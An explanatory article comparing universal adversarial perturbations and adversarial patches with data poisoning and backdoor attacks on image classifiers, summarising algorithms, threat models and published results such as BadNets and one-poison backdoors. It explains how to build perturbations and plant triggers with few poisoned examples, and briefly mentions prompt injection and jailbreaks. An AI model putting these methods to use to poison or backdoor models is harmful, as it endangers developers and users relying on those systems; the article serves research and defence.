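# Comparing inference-time and training-time attacks on neural networks

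## What are inference-time and training-time attacks?

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. An inference-time attack tries to make a neural network misbehave by changing only the inputs that the finished model receives, such as a photograph, sound recording or sentence. A training-time attack instead changes the training data, code, weights or architecture (the layout of computations) that the deployed model comes from.

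An inference-time attack and a training-time attack can look much alike. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), an inference-time attack, is one fixed change, usually a faint pattern of pixel adjustments, that fools an unmodified model on most of the images an attacker adds it to. A backdoor, a training-time attack, is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model before it goes into use. The model works normally until an input contains the trigger, which may be a small patch, a word or some other feature, and then it gives the output the attacker wanted. In both cases an attacker can add the same pattern to many different images and make the model get them wrong, but only the backdoor requires tampering with the model beforehand.

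### Weights, loss and gradients

An image classifier takes in an image, as a list of numbers for the brightness of each pixel, and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "hen" or "stop sign". A neural network does this through layers of simple arithmetic. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. ResNet18, a fairly small network often used in this research, has about 11.7 million weights. The last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction.

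Training sets the weights. The training program works through images that people have already labeled. For an image x with correct label y, it computes the loss, L(f(x), y), which is low when the network f gives the correct label a high score and high when it does not. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. The program shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch, making many passes through the images. The weights stay fixed after training. Inference is running the finished model on new inputs.

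Many inference-time attacks exploit the fact that the loss depends on the image as well as the weights. Training adjusts the weights while keeping the images fixed, but an attacker who can read the weights can keep them fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient shows which small changes to the image would increase the loss on the correct label.

### Four attacks defined

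An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Most papers cap the size of the change at a perturbation budget, written ε, and measure that size with a norm. One common norm measures the largest change to any single pixel.

An ordinary adversarial example is made for one image, whereas a UAP has to work on most of them. *BackWeak* (2025), a paper on backdoor triggers, gives the usual formal condition. A perturbation v is universal if, for images x drawn from the data,

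Pr[ k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ] ≥ 1 − δ, with ‖v‖ ≤ ε,

where k(x) is the predicted label and δ is the share of failures the attacker will tolerate. The probability on the left is the fooling ratio. With δ = 0.2, the same v has to change the prediction on at least four images in five. Nothing in the formula fixes what the new label should be, so a plain UAP is an untargeted attack: it only forces an error. A targeted attack forces an output that the attacker picked in advance.

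Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides it by purpose. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the model's overall error rate, and targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify a few particular inputs. In both, the inputs at inference are clean. Backdoor poisoning instead puts a trigger into some training examples and gives them a label the attacker chose, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with that label.

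*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) defines the classic image backdoor by comparing a normal model θ with a backdoored model θ*. On an ordinary image x with correct label y, both models return y. When the trigger is added to make x*, the normal model still returns y, but the backdoored model returns the attacker's label y*. Under this definition, the trigger has no effect on a normal model, unlike a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), which works on normal models.

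### What a threat model states

A claim that an attack works means little without a threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker. A threat model should state the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and when the attacker acts.

The attacker's goal includes whether the attack is targeted. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, to black-box, where the attacker can only observe its outputs. There are many cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Access is separate from knowledge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the test inputs. The weakest position it lists is query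 access, in which the attacker can only submit inputs and read the predictions. Query access is often enough for an inference-time attack. According to the taxonomy, recent black-box methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries.

### Where each attack enters a model's life

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, split the life of a model into five stages. Their first stage, "pre-training", means the period before any training, when developers gather data. (In work on language models the same word means the first and largest round of training.)

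| Stage | What happens | What an attacker can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Developers gather and label examples, often from the web or from suppliers | Poison the data, including with examples that plant a backdoor |
| Training | The training program sets the weights | Plant a backdoor through control of the training procedure |
| Post-training | The finished weights exist as a file | Edit the weights directly |
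| Deployment | The model sits in the memory of a phone, camera or server | Flip individual bits of the weights in memory |
| Inference | The model receives new inputs | Submit adversarial examples, UAPs among them; add the trigger that sets off a backdoor |

The terms "training-time" and "inference-time" describe what the attacker changes more than when the attack happens. Flipping bits in a deployed model changes its weights, so it is a training-time attack even though it happens long after training.

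How the developer obtains the model determines how many of these stages an outsider can attack. Cinà and colleagues describe three arrangements. In the first, the developer trains a model from scratch on outside data, which an attacker may have tampered with. In the second, the developer downloads a model that somebody else has trained and fine-tunes it (trains it further from its existing weights), so both the data and the downloaded model may have been tampered with. In the third, the developer hands the whole training job to an outside firm, which controls everything except the dataset. The developer can still measure the accuracy of the returned model, but this check will not detect a good backdoor, which barely changes clean accuracy (accuracy on inputs without the trigger).

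Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training. Most documented cases involve systems that keep training after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, updated itself from its conversations, and the company took it down after users had been poisoning it for less than a day. This was a training-time attack, even though the users only sent messages to a deployed system, because those messages became training data.

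Inference-time attacks demand less of the attacker than training-time attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which a commercial detector of phishing pages marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, and researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, without computing any gradients.

### How the taxonomies draw the line

Attacks on neural networks are usually classified by when they occur. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage, whether the attacker tampers with data, labels, parameters or code. They place evasion, their term for attacks with adversarial examples, in the deployment stage. They divide attacks on generative AI the same way, and the inference-time attacks include prompt injection (text that overrides the instructions an application's developer has given to a language model).

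Backdoors do not fit this scheme well. The attacker plants one during training, but it has no visible effect until the model receives an input containing the trigger, which the attacker has usually added. Vassilev and colleagues classify backdoors as poisoning and add that they are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem by dividing attacks into three categories: those on training only, those on both training and testing (backdoors), and those during inference (evasion attacks). *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists three stages at which an attacker can inject a backdoor, including inference, when the attacker applies the trigger, though most other writers would call that activating the backdoor.

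*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by the direction of influence between data and models instead of by timing. Its data-to-model class includes poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a language model's safety restrictions. A taxonomy based on timing would separate jailbreaks from poisoning, because jailbreaks don't change the model's weights.

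Wu and colleagues offer the most exact statement of the difference, because they write all the attacks as versions of one optimisation problem. The attacker minimises a sum of three terms. The first, stealthiness, keeps the altered input close to the original (and, for an attack that edits existing weights, keeps the new weights close to the old). The second, benign consistency, asks for correct predictions on clean inputs. The third, adversarial inconsistency, asks for the attacker's label on altered inputs. Write w₀ for the weights of a normally trained model, w_ε for weights the attacker has influenced, x_ε for the altered input and y_ε for the label the attacker wants. The third term is then

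- for an adversarial example, L( f(x_ε; w₀), y_ε );
- for a backdoor, L( f(x_ε; w_ε), y_ε ).

The two attacks differ only in whether the attacker changes the model's weights. An attacker who uses adversarial examples leaves the weights unchanged, so the model still behaves correctly on clean inputs. A backdoor attacker has to preserve that behaviour while changing the weights, but has millions of extra numbers to adjust.

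### Two published comparisons

Few papers compare UAPs and backdoors directly. *CUBA* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) does so to show where its own attack fits, a "controlled untargeted" backdoor that spreads its errors randomly across a set of labels the attacker chooses. Its ratings are as follows:

| | UAP | Targeted backdoor | Controlled untargeted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attack happens | At inference | In training | In training |
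| Changes the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pattern added to the input | Fixed, outside the attacker's control | Controllable | Controllable |
| Where the errors go | Anywhere, at random | One chosen label | At random, within limits the attacker sets |
| How long it lasts | Temporary | Permanent | Permanent |
| How often it succeeds | Moderate | Higher | High |
| Fineness of control | Coarse | Fine | Medium |
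| Stealth | Limited | High | High |

They argue that a backdoor is permanent because it is stored in the model's parameters and so behaves consistently wherever the model is used, whereas a UAP may need repeated application and is easier to disrupt by preprocessing the input. They rate UAPs as less stealthy because the perturbations are typically visible. They also say that a backdoor trigger can take many forms, including physical objects and digital watermarks, while a UAP is usually limited to adding something to the pixels. Their threat model gives the backdoor attacker complete control of training, including the images, algorithm and architecture.

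Five years earlier, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared attacks first by the access the attacker needs. They distinguish three ways to plant a backdoor: poisoning the data; "trojaning", where the attacker controls training or edits the model directly; and their own "blind" attack, where the attacker changes part of the training code but never sees the data or the resulting model.

| Attack | Access to the model | Modifies the model | Access at inference | Universal and small pattern | Complex behaviour | Known defences |
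|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, one input each | Black-box, or none | No | Needed | No | Limited | Yes |
| UAPs | Black-box | No | Needed | No | No | Yes |
| Backdoor by poisoning | Changes the data | Yes | Needed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Backdoor by trojaning | Changes the model | Yes | Needed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blind backdoor | Changes the code | Yes | Optional | Yes | Yes | No |

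"None" in the first row applies only to untargeted attacks. The access entries list the minimum an attacker needs, so a UAP attacker may also have white-box access. "Universal and small" means that one pattern works on any image and covers very little of it, as little as a single pixel in the paper's experiments. "Complex behaviour" means making the model do something more elaborate than return one wrong label, such as switch to a different task. The "no" under known defences describes the situation in 2020, and the same paper proposes a new defence against the blind attack.

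*PNAct* (2025), a paper on backdoors in reinforcement learning, also compares the patterns that the two kinds of attack use. Designing an adversarial perturbation requires a method such as gradient-based optimisation, and random or simple patterns have limited effect, whereas a backdoor trigger can be as simple as a block of colour.

Wu and Zhang agree with Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov that a backdoor changes the model and a UAP does not, but they disagree about whether the attacker controls the output. Wu and Zhang call the errors a UAP causes "uncontrolled random", while Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that UAPs make an unchanged model assign any input to a label the attacker chooses. Sources also disagree about whether people can see a UAP. *BackWeak* describes the budget ε as what keeps it imperceptible.

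Wu and Zhang also give their grades in words, without figures. Control and success can be measured by the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that produce the output the attacker wanted. "Permanent" is harder to quantify. To test it, someone has to fine-tune or retrain a backdoored model and then check how much of the attack success rate remains.

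## How can one fixed perturbation fool a model on most inputs?

A UAP has to work even on images the attacker has never seen. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, shows how a single pattern can do this.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier sorts images of 10,000 pixels into two classes. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a score. A score above zero means the positive class, and one below zero means the negative class. Clean images score between 3 and 8 if they belong to the positive class and between −3 and −8 if they belong to the negative class.

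Now lower every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.1, and raise every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each pixel's contribution to the score falls by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. That is tiny, but all 10,000 contributions fall together, so the score falls by 10. If w stands for the weights, x for the image and v for the change, then

w·(x + v) − w·x = w·v = −10.

The change in score does not depend on the image x, so the same v lowers every image's score by 10. Scores in the positive class fall from between 3 and 8 to between −7 and −2, so the model now labels every image in that class negative. Images in the negative class keep their label. To flip those, the attacker would add −v instead.

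Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by only 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. Every clean image has a score much farther from zero than that.

In a deep network, the gradient of a score with respect to the pixels takes the place of w, and it differs from image to image. A change that lowers the score of one photograph may have no effect on the score of another. So the linear example explains why small changes can add up to a large effect on one image, but not why the same changes would do so on most images.

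### The first algorithm

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found such a pattern for all six image classifiers they tested. They measured the size of the perturbation v with two norms. The ∞-norm, ‖v‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value, and they capped it at ε = 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The 2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and they capped it at ε = 2,000, about 4% of the norm of an average image. They describe changes of either size as nearly imperceptible.

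Their algorithm builds v up from a set of sample images:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take an image x and check whether adding v already changes its label. If it does, go on to the next image.
3. If it does not, find the smallest extra push r that takes x + v across a decision boundary, which is a surface in the space of images where the predicted label changes. An earlier method called DeepFool finds a good approximation to r by treating the network as linear near the image.
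4. Add r to v. If v now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that does not. For the ∞-norm, this means cutting every pixel change back to at most 10.
5. Repeat, going through the images several times, until v fools the required share of them.

The universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) depends on the order in which the algorithm processes the images. For the same network, five different orders gave five UAPs that looked similar but pointed in almost unrelated directions, so a network has many UAPs.

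Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, and tested the resulting UAPs on 50,000 other ImageNet photographs. At a budget of 10 out of 255, the fooling ratio ranged from 77.8% to 93.7%, depending on the network. The UAPs did about as well on the new photographs as on the ones used to make them. For example, the UAP for the GoogLeNet network fooled it on 80.8% of the training images and 78.9% of the new ones.

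A UAP computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per label, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. That figure may overstate the algorithm's effectiveness. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reran the algorithm and got only 16% with 500 images and 55% with 10,000, both lower than the original results.

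### Training the perturbation like a set of weights

Later methods are simpler. They train the perturbation as if it were a set of weights, and leave the network's real weights alone. The goal is to find the v within the budget that makes the average loss as large as possible:

maximise (1/n) Σ L( f(xᵢ + v), yᵢ ), subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε,

where yᵢ is the label that the network gives the clean image xᵢ. At each step, the program adds v to a batch of images and computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to v. It then moves v in the direction that raises the loss and cuts it back to the budget.

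According to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021), the 2016 algorithm is slower than direct training because it handles one image at a time and uses DeepFool, itself one of the slower attacks. Direct training also gives higher fooling ratios, as *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) showed. The table gives the percentages that each paper reported for its own method, all at a budget of 10 out of 255. The first column combines AlexNet and its near copy, CaffeNet.

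| Method | Year | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 2016 | 93.3 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2020 | 96.2 | 88.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 90.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | 97.2 | 93.3 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 92.9 |

Before each update, the 2025 method slightly adjusts the images and a private copy of the network's weights so that the network gets the clean images right more easily. It then trains v on this adjusted pair, which is harder to fool. The attacked model stays unchanged, so this is still an inference-time attack. The extra step helps most when images are scarce. With 500 images, the method fooled GoogLeNet 88% of the time. Making a UAP for VGG-16 took about two hours and twenty minutes, compared with 28 minutes for plain training.

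All of these methods use the network's gradients, so they need white-box access to the target or to a similar model, but they need little data. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the perturbation that most disturbs the output of an early layer of the network, and reached a fooling ratio of 60% on VGG-19 with only 64 images. The images also don't have to come from the model's training set. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, compared many ways of making UAPs under the same conditions and found that photographs from Microsoft COCO worked about as well as those from ImageNet.

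### Do decision boundaries line up?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation for UAPs. They compared a UAP with random noise on CaffeNet, giving both a 2-norm of 2,000. The UAP fooled the network on 85% of images, while the noise fooled it on 10%. Random noise would have to be about ten times larger to fool the network on a typical image. If the decision boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, the best UAP would need to be about as large as that noise. They concluded that the boundaries must have directions in common.

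They tested this by computing the shortest push that changes the label of each of many images. This push is perpendicular to the nearest boundary, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces. They scaled the pushes to the same length, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much the pushes lie along each of a set of perpendicular directions. In the linear example, every push lies along the same line, so only one singular value would be above zero. CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, whereas those of random pushes would fall slowly, so a small number of directions accounts for most of CaffeNet's pushes.

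They then picked a random perturbation from the space spanned by the top 100 directions, out of roughly 150,000. It fooled the network on 38% of images they hadn't used in the calculation. This is good evidence that shared directions matter, because the perturbation was random in every other respect. But 38% is well short of the algorithm's 85%. They attribute the gap to the algorithm searching for the best direction in this space instead of taking one at random.

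The shape of the boundaries seems to matter as well as their direction. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, Moosavi-Dezfooli's group later compared a model with flat boundaries to one with curved boundaries and found that the curved model explained UAPs better.

A UAP also tends to push images toward the same few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that GoogLeNet misclassified images from most classes as one of several "dominant" labels, although the algorithm did not target any particular label. They suspect that these labels occupy large regions of image space. The effect resembles the linear example, in which v pushes everything toward the negative class. With two classes of equal size, that fools the model on only half the images, but with 1,000 classes a push toward a single label can change nearly every prediction.

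### Does the perturbation drown out the image?

In a 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues studied a network's outputs rather than its decision boundaries. They gave the network a photograph, a perturbation, and the two added together, and recorded its scores for all 1,000 labels each time. They then measured how closely the scores for the combined image correlated with the scores for each part.

To check the measure, they first took 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs and added the two images in each pair. In 445 pairs, the network gave the combined image the same label as one of the two photographs. The correlations identified that photograph in 96% of those cases.

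They then tried a UAP that pushes images toward the label "sea lion" on VGG-19. The combined scores followed those of the UAP and had almost no correlation with those of the photograph, even though a person would see mainly the photograph. A UAP with no chosen target also outweighed the photograph, but by less. With an ordinary adversarial perturbation, made for a single image, the combined scores stayed closer to those of the photograph, and the perturbation on its own behaved like noise. They concluded that a UAP contains features of its own, and that the images it is added to behave like noise.

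If that is right, the attacker's choice of images for making a UAP should hardly matter. They tested this with ImageNet and three other photograph collections, and on GoogLeNet the UAPs from all four produced the chosen label 59% to 60% of the time. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the images do need some of the structure of real photographs.

This doesn't explain why a pattern as faint as a UAP can outweigh a whole photograph. The 2021 survey points to the networks' high sensitivity to fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that some of their UAPs looked like images other researchers had designed to activate an edge-detecting layer. They suggest that if all networks learn to detect edges, adding edge-like noise is likely to confuse any of them.

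### Are the patterns useful features of the data?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial examples come from the data as much as from the network. They define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label:

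E[ y·g(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful even when an attacker picks the worst allowed change v for each image:

E[ min over v of y·g(x + v) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. The score in the linear example is non-robust because y·g(x) is between 3 and 8 on clean images, but an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 can lower it to between −7 and −2. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, robust or not.

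In their main experiment, they picked a new label at random for each image in a training set, added a small perturbation that made a standard network predict that label, and stored the altered image under it. To a person, the images would look mislabeled, such as a dog labeled "cat". A new network trained on these images alone did well on clean images with correct labels. Only the perturbations linked the training images to their labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify real images.

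This does not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples by Preetum Nakkiran that do not use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of this kind "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features, which researchers extract from networks trained on labeled examples, are useful at all.

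*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test for UAPs. It repeats the mislabeling experiment on a ten-class version of ImageNet, once with ordinary perturbations and once with UAPs that each push images toward a chosen label. The network trained with ordinary perturbations classified 74.5% of clean test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for the network trained with UAPs and 10% for guessing. UAPs therefore contain some useful features, but far fewer than ordinary perturbations.

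The resulting network's accuracy fell quickly as Park and colleagues made each perturbation work on more images. It dropped to 34.3% when they used 16 images per perturbation instead of one, and to 19.1% when they used 256.

UAPs look more meaningful to people than ordinary perturbations do. When Park and colleagues magnified UAPs, they could make out birds, cat heads and the outlines of cars. They also cut random squares out of the UAPs and tested each one separately. The squares that fooled the network most often were also the ones that looked most like the target. UAPs kept part of their effect when shifted, whereas ordinary perturbations did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. However, UAPs transferred less well to other networks than ordinary perturbations did. Park and colleagues studied only UAPs with a chosen target.

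Useful features in the data therefore explain ordinary adversarial examples better than they explain UAPs. The other two explanations fit UAPs more closely, and they are compatible. If many boundaries face the same way, a single direction can raise the score of the same label on many images, and Zhang and colleagues call a pattern that does this a feature. Neither explanation yet predicts how strong a UAP a given network will have.

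### Adversarial patches

An attacker who does not mind being noticed can use an adversarial patch, which completely replaces a small part of the image instead of changing every pixel a little. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) trained the patch in much the same way as a UAP, but at each step they placed it on a random photograph at a random position, size and angle, so it had to work almost anywhere in any scene.

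"Adversarial Patch" tested a patch printed as a sticker. A network labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch was much more effective than a picture of a real toaster. The paper's explanation is that these networks learn to give one label per image, so they have to pick out the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to them than real objects.

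A patch like this can look just like a backdoor trigger, but it works on a model that nobody has tampered with. Somebody can also print an adversarial patch and put it on a table, although Wu and Zhang list physical form as an advantage of backdoors over UAPs.

### Newer architectures

Most of these results come from convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut the image into tiles and compute how they relate to one another. Early studies often reported that transformers were harder to fool. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, many of those studies unfairly compared large, extensively pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

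Attacks designed for one kind of network often work less well on the other. The review reports this for adversarial examples in general, and *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), which presents an attack on a transformer for 3D vision, notes the same for UAPs. Patches can still be effective. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested patch attacks developed for convolutional networks on four transformers that detect whether an image contains a person. The success rate ranged from 40% to over 99%, depending largely on how the transformer had been pre-trained.

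Transformers are also vulnerable to UAPs. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, and many chatbots that accept images use one to process them. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained a single UAP against a pool of 64 CLIP models, with a budget of 12 out of 255, and tested it on nine others, most of them transformers. Across eight sets of images, these nine models lost an average of 76% of their clean accuracy.

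Universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) made for CLIP models looked like buildings mixed with scraps of text, even though they had no chosen target. The models associated them with unrelated things, such as cheese. UAPs made for models trained on satellite and aerial images looked like aerial images, which suggests that the patterns come at least partly from the training data.

The same UAP also affected systems that combine a CLIP model with a language model, though its effect varied much more. It cut the quality of one system's captions by 64%, but reduced another's accuracy at answering questions about photographs by only 4%.

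## How does an attacker plant a backdoor?

A backdoor attacker can add a new weakness to the model, while a UAP attacker has to work with the weights the model already has. In the linear classifier, adding this weakness takes only one extra weight.

### One extra pixel

Suppose the images have one more pixel, in a corner, which is 0 (black) in every clean image. The attacker gives this pixel a weight of −20 and leaves the other 10,000 weights alone. On a clean image, the new pixel adds −20 × 0 = 0 to the score, so the score does not change and no test on clean images can reveal the new weight. Setting the pixel to 1 lowers the score by 20. Images in the positive class, which scored between 3 and 8, now score between −17 and −12, so the classifier labels them all negative.

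Ordinary training can set this weight, so the attacker doesn't have to set it by hand. When a linear classifier is trained, each image changes a weight in proportion to the value of the pixel that the weight multiplies. Clean images have a 0 in the corner, so they don't change the corner weight. If the attacker adds a few positive images with the corner pixel set to 1 and the label "negative", those images alone determine the corner weight, and training lowers it.

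In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. If the clean data leave some input feature unused, such as a pixel that is always black, then on all clean data the best linear classifier trained with the poisoned example behaves exactly like the best one trained without it. They checked this by adding a feature that was 0 in every clean example. On 100 test examples, the clean and poisoned models' predictions matched to two decimal places.

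Photographs rarely have an unused pixel, so for these Peinemann and colleagues made the poisoned example from a random pattern. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a pattern almost certainly has little in common with any real image. They tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with a network that separates vehicles from animals. One poisoned example among about 50,000 was again enough. However, the trigger was conspicuous, because the pattern they added to test images had a norm about four times that of the largest clean image.

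### The training objective

Deep networks have no single weight for the trigger, so the attacker states the goal as a loss and lets training find the weights. Write T(x) for the image x with the trigger added, y for its correct label, y* for the attacker's label and w for the weights. The attacker wants the w that minimises

(1 − π) · average of L( f(x; w), y ) + π · average of L( f(T(x); w), y* ).

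The first average keeps the model accurate on clean examples, and the second trains the backdoor into it. The poisoning rate π is the share of the training set that carries the trigger.

When an attacker poisons the data, the victim's training program does this calculation for them. It minimises the average loss over the whole training set, and that average equals the sum above once some examples carry the trigger and the attacker's label.

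The two parts conflict very little in practice, even though weights that detect the trigger could have made the model worse at its normal job. Goldblum and colleagues attribute the lack of conflict to the capacity of neural networks, which can memorise specific patterns without losing overall accuracy.

### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the first two papers on backdooring modern deep networks, considers a customer who outsources training to a dishonest firm. The customer specifies the architecture, so the firm can't attach a separate trigger detector. It has to find weights that make one ordinary network both perform the customer's task and detect the trigger.

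Their simplest test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, on which a normal network was 99.5% accurate. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where every clean image was dark. They copied randomly chosen training images, added the pixel, changed the labels and retrained the network on the enlarged set. They did this for all 90 combinations of a digit and a wrong label. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell. The attack success rate was at least 99.91% every time.

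They also trained a network to read every triggered digit as the next one up, which it can only do if it recognises the digit as well as the trigger. The attack worked on more than 99% of triggered images. Some filters in the network's first layer had become dedicated to detecting the trigger.

The attack worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set. Larger shares made the backdoor more reliable but increased the error on clean images. In some runs Gu and colleagues also had to change training settings, such as the step size, which a firm in charge of training can do but a data supplier cannot. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the other early paper, by Chen and co-authors, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling training and with far fewer poisoned examples.

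A second test used 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs, depending on the trigger. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

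Clean accuracy held up less well here than on the digits. The normal network averaged 90.0%, and the backdoored ones 89.3% (square), 87.1% (bomb) and 90.2% (flower). With the bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed that drop.

### Why a few poisoned images are enough

An attacker can add a bright corner pixel to a handwritten 7 and label it "3". The digit's shape doesn't explain the label, but the pixel does, as it does on every poisoned image. The rule "bright corner means 3" is also much simpler than any rule for telling a 3 from an 8.

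In *BackdoorBench*, a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tracked the loss on clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images as networks learned such rules. In most cases the loss fell faster on the poisoned images, and faster still with a stronger trigger or a higher poisoning rate.

In an attack that blends a second picture faintly into the whole image, poisoned images produced larger gradients than clean ones, and their gradients were more consistent with one another. The proposed explanation is that all the poisoned images push the network toward the same label, while the clean images push it toward ten different ones. But at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, there were too few poisoned images for their combined effect to dominate.

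The small patch used in BadNets was an exception, because the network learned it more slowly than it learned the clean images, although the attack success rate still ended up high. This is probably due to augmentation, in which training programs randomly change images to help a network generalise. These changes can disrupt a very small patch. A trigger that is easy to learn therefore helps the attacker, but the attack can still succeed if the network learns the clean images first.

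In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data. They call a feature strong if adding one training example that contains it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. A rare breed of dog is a strong feature, and grass is a weak one. They assume that a trigger is the strongest feature in the poisoned dataset, reasoning that any stronger feature would make a better trigger.

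*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much poison an attacker needs for a very small model. Let π be the fraction of training examples that are poisoned, and α the distance the trigger moves an image. In a linear model, the poisoned examples tilt the weights by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger then moves a test image a distance α along that tilt, so the total effect is proportional to πα². To keep the effect constant as π shrinks, α has to grow as 1/√π. An attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong.

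They then added one feature that the model can learn, the square of the input along some direction. Training on the poisoned data pushes that direction towards the trigger's, and the effect becomes proportional to πα⁴. An attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned examples then needs a trigger only about 3.2 (100^¼) times as strong. So the ability to learn new features, which makes deep networks useful, also makes them easier to backdoor. In Seddik and Seddik's experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger than networks with frozen features at every poisoning rate.

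### How success varies with the poisoning rate

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images by adding a white 3 × 3 pixel square in the corner. They tested three simple classifiers, none of them a neural network, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% in every case. For logistic regression, a linear method, the success rate on Fashion-MNIST was 96.7% at the lowest poisoning rate, 98.8% at the middle one and 98.7% at the highest. Clean accuracy usually changed by about a percentage point or less, and the largest drop was 3.3 points.

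Those rates are too high to show where the attack begins to fail. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) went much lower with a BadNets-style trigger and a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10:

| Poisoned images (of 50,000) | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 91.8% |
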